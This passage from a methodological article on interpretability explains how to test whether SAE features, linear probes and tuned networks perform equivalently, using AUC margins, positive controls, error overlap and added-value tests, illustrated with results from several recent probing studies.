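| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.174 | 0.198 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
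| Pythia 410M | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.043 |

Carmichael classes the last three as models in which the signal has collapsed. The paper gives no intervals for the leads, but one can be calculated from the table for the average lead in the other seven models. That average is 0.044, with a 90% interval from 0.034 to 0.054 if the models count as independent. The whole interval lies outside the margin, but it is probably too narrow because five of the seven models belong to one family.

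The two analyses differ in several ways:

| | Matched comparison | Tuned comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Network's training settings | Same as the linear probe's | Best of 12 on validation data |
| Reported scores | Data split not specified | Separate test data |
| Models | Ten, without names | Ten named models, three with a collapsed signal |
| Analysis | TOST on the average gap | A lead for each model, without intervals |

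The better settings are the most likely reason for the different results, but the models and data may also have contributed. The tuned comparison also has a weakness, because Carmichael describes a search over settings for the network but not for the linear probe. A longer training run or another learning rate might have raised the linear probe's score too. In Johny and Sankoorikal's study, most of an apparent gain disappeared once both sides had the same search.

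Carmichael chose the layer by the linear probe's scores, which may have favoured that probe. For Llama 3.2 3B, the tuned network scored 0.102 at the chosen layer and 0.147 at a later one. So the experiments show that a tuned network can beat a linear probe with fixed settings by more than 0.03. It is still unknown whether the network would beat an equally well tuned linear probe by that much.

Carmichael also compared the linear probe with an SAE on GPT-2. A probe on all 24,576 latents scored 0.255, while the linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.288. The gap of 0.033 is just larger than the margin Carmichael used for the two-layer network.

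### Checking that the comparison could have revealed a gap

Two readouts can pass an equivalence test because they perform alike or because something in the study hides the difference. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The researcher adds a readout known to be worse than the reference by more than the margin, and checks that it does not pass as equivalent under the same analysis.

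One can make such a readout by damaging the reference. Pick a random share q of the test texts and replace each one's score with the score of another text drawn at random from the whole test set. On average, this lowers the AUC by

q × (AUC − 0.5)

For a probe with an AUC of 0.90, damaging 15% of the scores lowers the AUC by 0.06, twice a margin of 0.03. If the damaged copy passes TOST, the standard error is probably too small or the code contains a mistake. The opposite check is to refit the reference probe on a new training sample and compare it with the original. If the refitted probe fails TOST, either the study has too little power or refitting changes the probe too much for the margin.

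Natural controls are often available too. Carmichael scored four simple statistics of GPT-2's activations, including their overall size and the share that are active. Their partial correlations ranged from −0.110 to −0.002, compared with 0.282 for the linear probe. A probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014. The measure can therefore separate a useful readout from a useless one, but these results don't show that it can detect a gap of 0.03.

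For SAEs, an early training checkpoint can serve as the inferior readout. Chanin tracked the benchmark scores during training and found that two of them fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Both of these benchmarks delete latents and measure the effect on a probe, rather than reading a label from the latents. Finding equivalence on either one would mean little, because a less trained SAE can score higher than a more trained one.

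Chen and colleagues used a positive control to interpret a null result. Supervised fine-tuning changed their measure by 0.057 to 0.061, while two supervised fine-tuning reruns differed by only 0.034 to 0.038. This showed that the method could detect some changes. A light course of reinforcement learning changed the measure by about as much as its own reruns differed. Chen and colleagues still call the reinforcement learning result a non-detection and stress that they ran no equivalence test. A positive control shows that a study can detect a gap as large as the control's, but not whether it can detect a smaller one.

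The difficulty of the task limits what any control can reveal, because two readouts can agree closely on a very easy or very hard task without having much in common. In Kantamneni and colleagues' task of detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, a latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had a validation AUC of 1.0, but a simple text search for the phrase would also score 1.0. At the other extreme, the linear probe and the tuned network differed by only 0.014 on Llama 3.2 3B, where both were close to Carmichael's detection floor.

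A simple text rule can show how much of a task is trivial. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. A rule that predicts failure whenever the word "keys" appears has an AUC of 0.838, practically the same as the best latent's 0.839. The regression on raw activations beats both by 0.09, so the task leaves room for a better readout. If a simple rule came within the margin of the reference, the task could not show that a feature had matched anything more than the rule.

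## What does equal performance say about what the model represents?

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, the "keys" rule matched the best SAE latent. The match doesn't show whether the latent responds to that word, to something else that correlates with GPT-2's failures, or to both. An AUC reduces the ranking of thousands of pairs to one number, and many different rankings give the same number. An equivalence test therefore can't show by itself that two readouts with equal AUCs use the same information or the same mechanism in the model.

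### Equal AUCs with different mistakes

Suppose a single feature and a linear probe both look for texts about Italy. The feature responds mainly to place names and the probe mainly to food. Here are invented scores for eight texts:

| Text | Feature | Probe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 (names only a city) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Positive 2 (names both) | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Positive 3 (names both) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
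| Positive 4 (names only a dish) | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Negative 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Negative 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Each readout ranks one positive text below all four negative texts, so each misranks 4 of the 16 positive-negative pairs and has an AUC of 0.75. If a score above 5.5 counts as "yes", each classifies seven of the eight texts correctly. But the readouts don't misrank any of the same pairs.

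A larger test set would not reveal this. With 1,600 texts per class in the same proportions, the 90% interval for the gap would be ±0.029, and the two readouts would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03.

Comparing the readouts text by text does reveal the difference, and the correlation between their scores is −0.40. With real data, it is better to calculate the correlation separately for positives and negatives, because any two readouts that separate the classes well will have correlated scores over the whole test set, even if they respond to different things.

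The readouts also give the same yes-or-no answer on only six of the eight texts, the lowest agreement possible when each makes one mistake. A high agreement rate can mean little, because two readouts that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of texts even if their mistakes are independent.

Very high agreement between two readouts is stronger evidence than equal accuracy. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of texts on which they disagree. If they disagree on 10 of 1,000 independent texts, the true disagreement rate is below 1.7% with 95% confidence, and so is the gap in accuracy. Researchers can calculate this bound without labels.

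### Does the candidate add anything to the reference?

In the example, adding the two scores ranks every positive above every negative, which neither readout does alone. To test for this kind of added value, the researcher fits a small classifier to both readouts' scores on training texts, then compares its AUC on test texts with the AUC of the reference alone. A gain means that the candidate's score contains information about the label that the reference's score lacks. To check whether the reference's score also contains information that the candidate's lacks, the researcher compares the joint classifier with the candidate alone.

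The possible gain depends on how closely the two readouts' scores agree within each class. The table is for two readouts, each with an AUC of 0.90, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread in both classes and a threshold midway between the class averages.

| Correlation within each class | Texts on which they disagree | AUC of the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.931 |
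| 0.8 | 13% | 0.912 |
| 0.95 | 7% | 0.903 |

To claim that the candidate adds nothing of note, a researcher needs an upper confidence limit on the gain that lies below a margin.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested whether a language model's hidden states (activations) help detect its wrong answers beyond everything available from its output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice exam.

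The reference combined five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the wording of the question, and token probabilities together with consistency over repeated answers. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each kind and another regression to the five resulting scores. They then added a sixth score from a linear probe on the hidden states and kept everything else the same.

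| Model and task | Output alone | Hidden states alone | Together | Gain over output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

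The second row comes closest to a match. Qwen made 318 errors in 1,750 multiple-choice answers. If the two AUC estimates correlate at about 0.6, the 90% interval for the gap between them runs from roughly −0.013 to +0.031, so a slightly larger exam might well have shown equivalence within 0.03. But the two sources together scored 0.029 higher than the output alone and 0.020 higher than the hidden states alone, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

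On the identifier task, the gains look negligible because the output alone is nearly perfect. Li and colleagues conclude that a readout with a high AUC of its own may add little, which is true in units of AUC. But the tasks differ much less when the gains are measured as a share of the pairs that the output misranked. By that measure, the gains were 14% for both models on identifiers, compared with 16% and 24% on multiple choice.

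The study also sets a non-inferiority tolerance of 0.02 to check that the combined reference is well built, not to compare hidden states with output. If the reference were worse than one of its own five parts, hidden states could appear to help merely by making up for that weakness. Li and colleagues required the reference to be no more than 0.02 worse than each part. They chose this number before the labels were available for analysis, and they say it has not been externally validated. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the reference was 0.006 worse than the token probabilities and consistency signals alone, but it passed because the lower confidence limit was −0.011. The gain from hidden states is 0.023 over that part, compared with 0.029 over the combined reference.

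They also used a stricter check, which required the lower limit of the interval for the gain to exceed the same 0.02. Only Llama's multiple-choice result passed, while Qwen's lower limit was 0.019.

The gain from hidden states depends on how much the reference includes. Llama usually explains its answers, but its first reference contained only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full explanation, the reference improved from 0.747 to 0.769 and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the token probabilities and consistency signals from Qwen's reference, the gain rose to 0.257, even though the joint classifier got worse.

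An equivalence result depends just as much on how the hidden states are read. When a neural network replaced the linear probe, the gain on Qwen's multiple-choice answers was only 0.0045, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to +0.0095. A researcher using a margin of 0.01 could have concluded that the hidden states add nothing of note. But the linear probe had gained 0.029 from the same hidden states, so the bound applies to the neural probe's score and not to the information in the activations.

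### A match on one kind of text

Two readouts that make different mistakes can perform equally on one test set and differently on another. In the example about Italy, city-only and dish-only texts each make up a quarter of the positives, so the two readouts' mistakes lower their AUCs by the same amount. In a set of restaurant reviews, 40% of the positives might name only a dish and 10% only a city. The feature's AUC would then fall to 0.60 and the probe's would rise to 0.90. If both readouts ranked each kind of text the same way, their AUCs would be equal for any mix.

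In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from an American medical licensing exam, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles. Using only the textbook style, they then trained probes on four language models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

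They compared a logistic regression with a difference-of-means probe, which fits no weights. It subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones and scores each text by its position along that direction. These are the average AUCs over the four language models:

| Style | Logistic | Difference of means | Difference of means minus logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | −0.02 |
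| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | −0.01 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | +0.06 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 | −0.01 |

The two probes differ by only 0.003 on average across the four styles, but difference of means has a large advantage on clinical notes, which consist of abbreviations and fragments. The figures for the three rewritten styles include facts from the training set. On held-out facts alone, the advantage on clinical notes is 0.070.

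The probes were close on textbook questions, but four models are too few to establish equivalence even there. With models as the units of analysis, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.051 to +0.008. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights ties the logistic probe too closely to the textbook style. Refitting the probe with weaker and stronger penalties would test that explanation.

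They also compared the logistic probe with the probability that the language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B, both methods had an average AUC of 0.770 over the four styles, but the probe's AUC was 0.028 higher on patient-style texts and 0.031 lower on clinical notes. To claim equivalence across several kinds of text, a study needs to test each kind separately, and every test has to pass.

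### One label and many factors

A probe's AUC sometimes stays high on new data even though the probe fails to recover most of what the activations contain. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic activations whose underlying factors they knew. Each activation vector was a weighted sum of ten active factors, drawn from a pool of 50 to 10,000, and had fewer dimensions than the pool had factors. The researchers trained a linear probe to estimate every factor, then tested whether one of its outputs could detect a high value of the first factor.

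That output's AUC stayed near 0.93 as the pool grew, even on combinations of factors that were absent from training, but the average correlation between the probe's outputs and the true factors fell to 0.07. The correlation also fell on combinations that were in training, so the cause was the growing number of factors rather than the unfamiliar combinations.

The two numbers are compatible because the AUC concerns one factor and the correlation averages over thousands. That factor was probably also easier to learn. The data generator set its activation separately, whereas a typical factor in the largest pool was active in only about one sample in a thousand.

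The missing information was still in the activations. Given the true directions, a slower method searched for a sparse combination of them for each sample and recovered the factors with an average correlation of at least 0.83 at every pool size. So a single latent matching a linear probe on one label is weak evidence of how well either would recover other concepts from the same activations.

### Reading a label and using it

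Two probes can give identical scores on every text even if the model uses only one of the values they read. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a model stores the same yes-or-no value in two coordinates of its activations. One probe could read the first coordinate and another the second. They would have the same AUC and agree on every text, and combining them would not improve on either one. But if the later layers use only the first coordinate, deleting it will ruin the model's performance, while deleting the second will have no effect.

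To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the model's activations as it runs. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it needs the information. Jiang tried this on a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the direction reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third. But a new probe, trained on the altered activations, still decoded the nesting depth with 100% accuracy, as the original had. The deletion had disturbed the model without removing the information, so the drop couldn't show that the model needed it. Likewise, if deleting a direction has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the information.

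Jiang's alternative is to keep fitting linear probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task after this procedure, but less than 3% after random subspaces of the same size were deleted. This is evidence that the models used the information in the deleted subspace, but it doesn't show that they used it along the direction any particular probe found.

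### The claim that an equivalence verdict supports

For a feature and a probe that pass with a margin of 0.03, a defensible statement would be:

> On held-out texts of this kind, the feature and the probe differ by at most 0.03 in their probability of scoring a positive example above a negative one.

This justifies using the feature instead of the probe to rank such texts, for example to decide which prompts a person should review first, but not to trigger an action whenever a score crosses a fixed threshold. For the logistic probe on Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.04 on colloquial ones and 1.00 on clinical notes. A feature that replaces a probe in a system with a fixed threshold needs its own threshold, checked on the texts the system will receive.
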